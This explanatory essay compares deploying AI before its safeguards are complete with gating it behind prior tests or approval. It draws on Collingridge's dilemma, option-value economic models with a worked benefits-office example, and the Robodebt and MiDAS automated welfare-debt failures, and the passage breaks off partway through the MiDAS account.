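# Deploy First or Gate First: The Order of AI Rollout and Governance in Government, Healthcare and Frontier Labs

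## The choice between governing after deployment and gating before it

An organisation that adopts artificial intelligence must put the system to work and make sure that it is accurate and safe enough for that work, but it can do these in either order. Under a deploy-first approach, the organisation puts the system into real use before its safeguards are complete and adds the rest in response to what happens. A gate-first approach requires the system to meet a condition, such as a test, a trial, an assessment or an approval, before anyone may use it. Government agencies, hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced AI models have tried both orders, and mixtures of the two.

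Suppose a vendor offers a county benefits office a tool that reads applications for housing support and flags the ones that look fraudulent. The office has a four-month backlog, and people in it are going without money they are owed. In the vendor's own tests, the tool agreed with experienced caseworkers nine times out of ten. Nobody knows how well it will work on this county's applications, or when used by tired staff inclined to accept whatever it flags. The director could switch it on next Monday and correct what goes wrong, or spend six months on checks while the backlog grows. Switching it on now would put some honest applicants through a fraud inquiry, but the delay would keep a larger number waiting for their money.

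### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of this predicament comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Collingridge wrote about whole technologies, but single purchases pose a similar problem. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling), he observed that while a technology is young and still controllable, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences show, control "has become costly and slow". The book's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the car's design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Now that those harms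 are plain, the car's design and use are hard to change.

A technology gets harder to control as other things adjust to it, because changing it then means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, describes a political side to this, in which groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather round it and obstruct later limits. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge took as signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

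Collingridge expected forecasts of a new technology's effects to fail, so he favoured decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small expense. His conclusion differs from the way people often read the dilemma, as an argument for regulating early. For the benefits office, his approach would favour a monthly subscription over a five-year contract, and keeping the old process running for a while.

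Croy saw a problem with this advice. Keeping a technology correctable requires spending on monitoring and on alternatives held in reserve, and by Collingridge's own premise nobody can estimate those costs early on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee the smog of later decades, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either. The mistakes might also prove too trivial to justify the expense. Croy responded by arguing that prediction is a matter of degree, since forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors could have said about the car in 1908.

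The historical record supports Croy on this point. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that authorities did better when the mechanism of harm was familiar, even if the technology was new. They struggled when the risk depended on how people and institutions responded to an innovation, or when the capability was diffuse and poorly defined. The benefits tool carries both familiar and unfamiliar risks. The office can measure the tool's error rate on last year's applications before buying it, but it is much harder to find out in advance how caseworkers will behave after six months of reading its flags.

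### From full deployment to prior approval

The director has several choices between switching the tool on for everyone and forbidding its use until a regulator approves it. They differ in how many people the tool can affect before anyone has evidence about it.

| Strategy | What it means | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | Everyone uses the system from the start, and safeguards follow | All caseworkers see the flags from Monday, and managers fix faults as complaints arrive |
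| Staged release | Access widens in steps, with a decision at each step to continue, change or stop | One district starts in May and three more in July, if the error rate holds |
| Pilot | Real use, limited in scale and time, meant to inform a decision about wider use | One team works with the flags for eight weeks, after which managers decide |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases, but the people who decide do not see its output | Caseworkers decide as before, and analysts compare their decisions with the hidden flags |
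| Gate before any use | Nobody may use the system until it meets a condition | An independent reviewer must pass the tool before the contract starts |

In a silent trial, caseworkers don't see the tool's flags, so its mistakes affect no applicant, but the trial cannot show how caseworkers react to a flag. A pilot can show this, but it exposes applicants to some real errors. Both are of little use if the office has already signed for the whole county, because the "pilot" is then the first month of full deployment. The strategies can also be combined. A regulator may accept the results of a silent trial as evidence for passing a gate, and a government may impose a retroactive gate, which requires systems already in use to meet a condition or stop operating.

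Every strategy that gives caseworkers the tool depends on post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring a system's performance and harms while it is in use. An office that deploys first and measures nothing is not governing the tool.

### Authority, means and cost

Officials who promise that they can always turn a system off may be making any of three claims. One is that they have the authority to decide to stop using it. A county director may want to drop a tool but lack the power to do so because the state government bought it for every county. The vendor may also withdraw the tool without asking the director.

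The choice also depends on whether rollback is technically possible. Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a system or to the process it replaced. It is simple when the vendor runs the tool on its own computers and the paper process still exists. It is close to impossible when a developer has released a model with open weights, because the model's parameters are public and anyone can keep and run a copy.

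The reversal cost of a system is the money, time, lost output and unrepaired harm involved in withdrawing it. In the first week, withdrawal may take only an email and a meeting. Two years later, the office has let a dozen caseworkers go, the remaining staff have forgotten how to screen an application by hand, and the contract carries an exit fee. Lock-in is this growth in reversal cost as contracts, workflows, skills and staffing adapt to a system. Part of the reversal cost may fall on people outside the office, such as a family that lost its home after a wrongful refusal and does not get it back when the office withdraws the tool.

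Collingridge had a version of this distinction. Genus and Stirling explain that corrigibility is the ease of fixing particular errors, while controllability is how well, how fast and how cheaply society can redirect the technology as a whole. A technology can be corrigible without being controllable. A vendor that patches every reported fault within a week makes its tool very corrigible, but may also make it increasingly hard for the office to leave.

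### The case for deploying first

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) argues that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, with the burden of proof on whoever would stop them. His argument is mainly that people learn what a technology does by using it and making mistakes, and that they adapt in ways no planner anticipates. Thierer argues that a policy built around worst cases therefore also prevents the best ones, and loses the lessons that failures would have taught. OpenAI has given a related reason for releasing its models in steps.

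Thierer accepts that precaution may make sense where the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He also distinguishes rules that a government imposes on everyone from caution that a family, business or other organisation chooses for itself, which he thinks may be far wiser. His argument therefore does not apply to a hospital that chooses to hold back a diagnostic tool until it has run its own trial.

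In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer complained that scholars who cite Collingridge in favour of early control rarely supply a blueprint for it. He thinks societies muddle through. The history of car pollution gives this view some support. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this kind of pollution control as a qualified success, provided that nature does not collapse in the meantime.

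In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee in May 2025, Thierer applied the same reasoning to AI. He argued that civil rights law, consumer protection, product liability and recall powers already cover the harms, and he asked Congress for a "learning period" moratorium on state and local AI rules. But many of these remedies apply after an injury, and they often require a victim who knows about it. For example, an applicant moved to the back of the queue by a hidden score may never find out.

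Others in this camp count delay itself as a harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, lists uses of AI that slow approval would hold up, from reading scans to matching patients with clinical trials. Its boldest claim is that delaying a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because it would affect the whole economy. Large firms can also survive a long approval process that a start-up or a university lab would not. The argument from delay is strongest where the existing service is bad, as in an office with a four-month backlog, and weaker where the old process works tolerably and the tool would only save some money.

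British officials have turned a milder version into a method. Crabolu (2026), in *Testing, Learning and Adapting*, quotes the minister Pat McFadden on replacing the wish to get a service right first time with the question "How do we make this better by next Friday?" In May 2026 the government published formal guidance, *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), as an annex to the Magenta Book, the Treasury's manual on evaluation. *Test and Learn* points out that officials often test the assumptions behind a policy only years after designing it, when discovering an error is extremely expensive. It recommends small real-world tests of the riskiest assumptions, with investment growing as confidence grows. Test, Learn and Grow (2026), the blog of a three-year programme to spread the method through central and local government, likewise describes work that "starts small".

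That is much closer to a pilot or a staged release than to full deployment. Voisey and colleagues also warn that the method works best where early signs of change appear quickly, and that it suits some settings poorly, such as infrastructure and "statutory systems" with little scope for iteration. A benefits office that decides legal entitlements may well be one such setting.

### The case for a gate

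Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argues that the remedies Thierer relies on, criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs), will be inadequate for the problems that complex algorithms create. Tutt would bar companies from selling or distributing certain classes of new algorithm until a federal agency had approved them, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale similarly argue that developers should justify a system in advance instead of merely being open about how it works.

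The FDA's history shows the harm that gating can prevent. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that an untested medicine killed patients, and a year later Congress gave the agency power to review drugs before they were sold. Basic safety testing would have shown that the mixture was toxic, but doctors and patients found out only after people had taken it and died.

A gate also pushes companies to study their products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that nobody understood much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The same pressure might make AI systems less opaque. A fine imposed after deployment is a weaker incentive, since a rich technology firm can budget for it. The best answer to Thierer's argument about learning is that, although people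 do learn from a product in use, a company that can sell it anyway has little reason to run an expensive study that might embarrass the company.

Gates can also fail. In *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, the AI Now Institute warns of "check-box certification" and regulatory capture by industry. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that the worst harms of AI come from interactions between models, institutions and incentives, which no advance classification of a product can account for. A company may pass every test while moving the risk somewhere less visible. Yet Paz also holds that some paths become impossible to reverse once markets and routines settle, so waiting until after deployment isn't safe either.

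A more everyday complaint is that reviews take up experts' time. *Proportionate by design*, a post by the consultancy Softwire, describes civil servants who must clear several overlapping reviews for one AI project, each with its own paperwork. The same few experts who fill in the forms would otherwise be testing the model on real cases and monitoring it in service. Senior officials surveyed by Softwire ranked governance processes as the biggest barrier to using more AI, though the post gives no sample size and the officials were judging a burden on themselves. The post still recommends a kind of gate, saying that teams should set their decision criteria before a test begins and be willing to stop a promising idea that fails.

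### Three questions for any deployment

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Thierer accepts precaution against irreversible catastrophe, and Tutt wants to require approval only for certain classes of algorithm. They disagree partly about the burden of proof and partly about facts: how much a test can reveal, how much is lost by delay, and how easily an organisation can back out of a deployment. Economists have built formal models of the trade-off among these factors.

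Some organizations would rather keep learning throughout development and use than choose between deploying first and governing first. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, wants developers and regulators to test and assess technologies together from early on. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), from Ireland's advisory council NESC, recommends permanent monitoring and evaluation to prevent lock-in. But monitoring can prevent lock-in only if someone has the authority, means and money to act on the findings. Whether people did act can only be judged case by case, by asking three questions.

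A fault that appears in use counts in favour of deploying first if no test could have caught it, but counts against doing so if testers would have found it quickly or had already reported it to managers who ignored it.

**Did the safeguards improve as a result?** They improved only if somebody changed a threshold, a contract, a procedure or a law. The whole defence of deploy-first depends on this step, but an organisation can skip it for years without anyone outside noticing.

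How much did the organisation spend to reverse the deployment, and what harm to the people affected by the system could not be repaired?

There will always be more evidence about systems in use, which leave complaints, audits and court records, than about systems that never passed a gate. A blocked system leaves almost no record, and no one can identify the applicants it would have paid sooner or wrongly accused. Evaluators therefore have to estimate what was lost by blocking it, or look at a comparable place that deployed a similar system.

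## What economic models say about waiting, learning and the cost of reversal

The formal study of this trade-off began with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, in which Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner deciding whether to build on wild land that cannot be restored afterwards and whose future value is uncertain. If the planner expects to know more in ten years, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge, while waiting keeps it because the planner can still build later. An ordinary comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out this asymmetry.

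OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines quasi-option value, which economists also loosely call option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Claude Henry, who all published on it in 1974. Delay has no such value if the outcome is certain, the step is easy to undo, or waiting yields no new information.

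Waiting can have option value even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome. It can raise that average because new information lets people drop bad projects and keep good ones. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this into a rule that investors should commit to a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information they would gain by waiting. The rule has exceptions in more complicated settings. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

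### A worked example

The benefits office and its fraud-flagging tool can serve as a small model, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The tool is good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.3. Counting the office and the applicants together, a good tool brings a net benefit of 10 per period and a bad one does net harm of 20 per period. There are two periods, and withdrawing the tool after the first costs R.

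Suppose first that the director will never find out which kind of tool it is. The average result of switching it on is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 per period, or 2 over the two periods. That is above zero, so a director who ignored learning would switch the tool on.

**Deploying at once and watching closely** also earns 1 on average in the first period, by the end of which the office knows whether the tool is good. Keeping a good tool adds 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, and withdrawing a bad one subtracts 0.3 × R, so the total is 8 − 0.3R. The formula holds only while R is 20 or less, because above that the office would lose less by leaving a bad tool running for the second period. At R = 20 the total is back to 2, and knowing that the tool is bad is worthless because withdrawing it loses as much as keeping it.

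**A perfect test lasting one period** earns nothing while it runs. The office then deploys the tool only if it is good, for an expected total of 7. Compared with deploying at once, the office gives up the average first-period gain of 1 and avoids the expected reversal cost of 0.3R. Under Bernanke's rule, the office should therefore deploy immediately only if 0.3R is less than 1. R must then be below about 3.3, a third of what a good tool brings in a single period, which is a demanding standard for "easy to reverse". A director who waits one period can expect 7 from the second period after learning everything, but only 1 after learning nothing. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value.

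**A weak test that misses half of bad tools** lets a bad tool through with probability 0.15. The expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3, which brings the total down to 4. Deploying at once is now better whenever R is below 13.3. The case for a gate depends heavily on how good the test is, and a poor test can be worse than none even when withdrawal is fairly expensive.

Monitoring can also be poor. If the office notices a bad tool only half the time, deploying first earns 1 + 7, minus 3 for the bad tools that stay in use and 0.15R for the ones it withdraws, for a total of 5 − 0.15R. That is worse than the perfect test even if R is zero, and better than the weak test only if R is below 6.7. Comparing a careful version of one approach with a careless version of the other will favour the careful one, whether that is deploying first or the gate.

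**A pilot at one-tenth scale** earns 0.1 in the first period. If it reveals as much as full use would, the second period again brings 7. If withdrawing from a tenth of the cases costs a tenth as much, the total is 7.1 − 0.03R.

| Strategy | Total | R = 0 | R = 5 | R = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once, monitoring catches every bad tool | 8 − 0.3R | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Deploy at once, monitoring catches half | 5 − 0.15R | 5 | 4.25 | 2.75 |
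| One-tenth pilot, fully informative | 7.1 − 0.03R | 7.1 | 6.95 | 6.65 |
| Perfect test | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Test that misses half of bad tools | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When a perfect test is available, the pilot is never the best choice, because full deployment beats it when R is below 3.3 and the test beats it when R is above 3.3. But the pilot is never far behind the best choice, which matters to a director who doesn't know what R will be. If only the weak test is available, the pilot beats it at every value of R. All of these results assume that a tenth of the cases is enough to reveal a bad tool.

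### When time alone brings the information

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the planner learns about the land without building on it. *Quasi-Option Value*, a 1985 note by Hanemann and Fisher, calls this "independent learning", meaning that information about the consequences arrives with time, whatever the planner decides. The best-known economic case for adopting AI slowly rests on the same assumption.

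In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage will grow with the technology's capabilities, and some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

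Their rule for each sector is close to Bernanke's. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds μ × λ × η × L, where μ is the current belief that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the lifetime loss from being stuck. In their numerical illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent, λ is 5 per cent and η is one half, so their product is 0.5 per cent. A sector should therefore wait while the loss from being stuck is more than 200 times this year's gain.

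The belief μ falls slowly. With these numbers it is still about 8 per cent after twenty quiet years and 3 per cent after forty. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up later, taking about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because it does more damage and partly because fast growth puts most of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little. This holds only when the possible damage is large. Where the possible harm is smaller than the output gained, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds adoption up, which probably better describes most tools that an office or hospital buys.

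The figures of 40 and 60 years only illustrate a mechanism, since nobody has measured λ or η for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values are hugely uncertain. The assumption that matters for deploying first is that the arrival of the disaster, and so the learning, doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. They defend it by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In their conclusion, they concede that people might learn something from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

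### When only use brings the information

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that one assumption and gets a different answer. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If nobody uses it, nobody learns about its harms, so waiting has no option value.

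Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The probability of harm is μ, and δ is the weight on the second period. If adoption is reversible at no cost, full adoption in the first period is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, which is positive when μ is less than (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff formula gives a plus.) The benefits office with free withdrawal is a case of this model with b = 10, d = 30, μ = 0.3 and δ = 1, and the formula gives the same total of 8.

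With those values of b, d and δ, the threshold for μ is one half. Without learning, the director should adopt only if μ is below one third. When the chance that the tool is bad is between 33 and 50 per cent, the office should therefore deploy even though it expects a loss in the first period, because deploying gives it information that it can use in the second. This argument for deploying first requires free withdrawal, perfect monitoring and the absence of an adequate test. At a 40 per cent chance of a bad tool, deploying has an expected payoff of 4, compared with 6 for a perfect one-period test.

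Gans also compares these results with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without any adoption. The table shows the effect on first-period adoption, relative to the level chosen by a planner who expects to learn nothing. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
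|---|---|---|
| Learning requires use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Learning happens in the lab | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Even when learning requires use, an optimist should show some restraint if deployment can't be reversed. In Gans's model, with the benefits office's numbers and no possibility of withdrawal, the best first step is to deploy in a little under 60 per cent of cases. That is worth about 3, compared with 2 for deploying everywhere and 1 for holding off entirely. Wider use makes the office more likely to find out if the tool is bad, but it also leaves more applicants stuck with a bad tool.

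Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman much more about how we learn about harm than about the logic of irreversibility. How we learn is a factual question, and the answer depends on the harm. Gans accepts that tests work when lab conditions match those outside, as they often do for medicines and building materials. Tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a system. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument, cites misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples.

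The opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. The 2024 model only weakly supports this advice. If the chance of discovering harm equals the share of adoption, a pilot at one-tenth adoption detects a bad tool only one time in ten, and the office will usually go on to deploy it everywhere. Under this assumption, the pilot in the worked example would be worth about 1.7 instead of 7.1. Small experiments are a good idea only if the chance of discovering harm among the first few users is much higher than their share of adoption, which is plausible for common faults but implausible for rare ones.

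### Testing, liability and disagreement about the risk

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) includes that kind of early learning in its model. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone or run a beta test on a limited group. More testers raise the chance of learning something, but the first testers add the most. In one version of the formula, where certainty requires testing the whole population, a test on a tenth of it succeeds about a third of the time. The paper also considers cases where a much smaller group is enough.

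Their main interest is who should decide on the test, given that developers and society may disagree about the danger. One solution is liability, under which the developer pays for whatever harm the algorithm does to others. If developer and society hold the same beliefs, the developer tests and releases exactly as society would want. But a developer who sincerely thinks the risk is small expects to pay little, and releases too early. A tax charged in advance could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer really believed, but developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried.

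Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should directly control how many people can use an algorithm, through a staged release. The regulator would first decide whether the developer may release it to everyone or only to a set number of testers, then use the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. They note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar "sandboxes", in which firms test products on a limited number of customers.

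The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The 2026 version finds that testing and conditional approval reach the best outcome without liability. That result depends on the generous assumptions that withdrawal after the test is free and that developers are never more worried than society. The paper also measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so even an overcautious regulator is right by definition.

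Other economists are more confident in liability. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two competing technologies and finds that rules applied after harm occurs, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues argue, however, that taxes on expected or actual harm generally fall short when developers have private beliefs. Their argument is stronger for a new kind of system that honest people disagree about widely than for a familiar one with a long record of liability claims.

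A regulator may not even know how quickly a developer is learning. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) find that the policy with the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns, is a sandbox with a hard limit. Below the limit, the developer pays no extra charge for each step, so it has every reason to stop if the news is bad. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, which is enough for it to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. If the harms are rare and extreme, both safe and dangerous technologies would go a long time without a disaster.

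In their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let a developer learn both by expanding the technology and by letting time pass. They also allow for side effects that appear only after enough time, so a week with a million users cannot reveal everything that a year with a thousand would. The best policy in their model is a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Of the policies with the same guarantee, it is the only one the regulator will not have reason to abandon halfway. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that expansion is irreversible, so an office that can switch a tool off in an afternoon has less need of a speed limit. They also leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would enforce it.

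Rules can be hard to reverse too. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, warns that governments which act early may lock in badly designed regulation. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, whatever one expects of the technology. In the worked example, this means spending on better tests, better monitoring and a lower R before anyone knows which will be needed.

### Who learns, who pays and how R grows

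The totals in the worked example include everyone's gains and losses, but the director may not consider them all. Suppose the tool always saves the office 10 per period in staff time, while a bad tool also costs wrongly accused applicants 30. The totals are the same as before, 10 for a good tool and −20 for a bad one. An office that looks only at its own budget gains 10 either way. Withdrawing a bad tool would cost the office R and the next period's 10, so it would never withdraw one, however good its monitoring.

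Acemoglu and Lensman cover part of this problem, since firms in their model adopt too fast because they bear only some of the damage. They propose taxes, or a ban on use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. But in their model, as in those of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues, whoever can act on evidence of harm has access to it. In a real benefits office, applicants may notice a fault first and the vendor may hold the data that would prove it, while the director who could end the contract may hear about neither.

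The cost of reversal does not rise with use in any of the three models, although Collingridge's dilemma suggests that it would. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being stuck with the technology, regardless of how long ago it adopted. Gans treats adoption as either free or impossible to reverse, and Guerreiro and colleagues make withdrawal free in their main model.

Adding a third period to the worked example shows how much this can matter. Withdrawal costs 2 after one period and 12 after two, by which time the office has lost the staff who knew the old process. If the office discovers a bad tool after the first period, deploying at once is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × (20 + 2) = 14.4, slightly more than the 14 it would get from a perfect one-period test. If it discovers the problem only after the second period, the value falls to 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × (40 + 12) = 5.4. Of the 9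 points lost, 6 come from further harm and 3 from the higher withdrawal cost. If withdrawal after two periods cost more than 20, it would exceed the harm from using the bad tool for the third period, and the director would do better on these figures to keep it.

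## Welfare debt and fraud systems deployed before they were checked

Governments in Australia and Michigan automated welfare decisions in the 2010s. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people who had received benefits, and Michigan's MiDAS system accused unemployment claimants of fraud. Officials in both places had early signs of serious error but carried on for months or years. The director in the worked example, by contrast, withdraws a bad tool as soon as the evidence arrives, provided that withdrawing it costs less than keeping it.

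Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules written by people and did not use machine learning. They are therefore poor evidence about faults peculiar to trained models, some of which may appear only in use. They are still relevant to the order of rollout, because any agency that automates a decision must choose whether to test the system first, which human checks to drop and how to handle complaints. Systems with fixed rules are also the easiest to test in advance, since an official can work through a few old cases with a calculator.

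### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared the earnings that recipients declared with the annual totals that employers reported to the tax office. The department treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if that did not settle the matter, asked employers for detailed pay records.

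Under Robodebt, the department based debts on the mismatch itself. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of the process by a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. The department sent recipients the annual figure and told them to confirm or correct it online. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed that the annual total was right, the system divided the total evenly across the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the department raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

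An example shows how this creates false debts. Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other sixteen fortnights of the year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in a fortnight. The student earned nothing while claiming, and so owes nothing. But the system spreads the annual total of $13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $500 in each. It counts $350 of that as excess income and calculates that each payment was $175 too high. Over sixteen fortnights the debt is $2,800, or $3,080 with the penalty.

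Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned $500 every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

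The savings depended on removing staff from the process. Compliance officers no longer examined the file or wrote to employers before the department raised a debt. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

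Officials knew about the central fault before launch. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) recounts that in 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In the same year the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent of them differed. Some of the differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, but a method that was wrong this often was unfit for billing people.

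A pilot in May and June 2015 covered 1,000 people and then another 1,600. About 60 per cent of them did not respond, far more than the budget forecasts had assumed. The department used averaging when people did not respond, so it could have predicted that most of its debts would rest on the unreliable figure. It began a larger programme on 1 July 2015 anyway, with staff still handling the cases, and launched the online version in July 2016. That September it went from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating the earlier steps. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

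The rollout had stages, but nobody used them, or most of the warnings that followed, to decide whether to continue. The last column of the table shows the time to 19 November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

| Warning | Response | Time until the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014: government lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | Officials remove any mention of averaging from the proposal to Cabinet | About 5 years |
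| Mid-2015: most people in the pilot do not respond | Staff draft a brief for the department's head, but a manager stops it | Over 4 years |
| Early 2016: Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tells managers that the process misses essential information | She writes to the department's head a year later, who does not engage with her concerns | Over 3 years |
| December 2016: the main body for welfare charities writes to the minister | The minister improves the online process and keeps averaging | 2 years 11 months |
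| March 2017: a tribunal rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | The department does not appeal, and goes on averaging in other cases | 2 years 8 months |
| August 2018: an outside law firm advises that averaging is not permitted | The Department of Social Services leaves the advice in draft | 1 year 3 months |
| September 2019: the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same view | The minister orders an end to averaging in November | 8 weeks |

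The Solicitor-General wrote that opinion only because two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, had taken the government to the Federal Court. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. It did so for everyone with an averaged debt, including people who may have owed something, because it had no lawful proof of any of the amounts. For that reason, nobody has established a final error rate for Robodebt.

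Compensation took much longer. A first class action, settled in November 2020, led to payments of about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* lists another $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. The three amounts add up to the $548.5 million in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The court approved the settlement in June 2026. In September, about 125,000 people were due a payment, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The oldest debts were for benefits from 2010.

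The scheme made a net loss of $565 million. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion up to 2021–22, but it saved about $406 million and spent $971 million on running the scheme and winding it up. The second settlement roughly doubles the loss. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a cost of more than $2.4 billion, which probably also counts the repaid and cancelled debts. Repayment could not undo all of the harm. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

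### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and its goals included better customer service and more accurate data.

The agency also let the software decide fraud cases. Federal court records in a related lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, describe the process. When the software found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire through an online account, which many former claimants had no reason to check. A late reply or no reply could lead to a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. Michigan also used averaging, as one of the rules spread a person's earnings evenly over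 a three-month period. The agency also used MiDAS to re-examine claims from the previous six years.

Australians who received Robodebt letters were billed for a debt, but claimants in Michigan were accused of deliberate dishonesty and could be fined tens of thousands of dollars. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) later described the consequences as the wrongful seizure of pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process.

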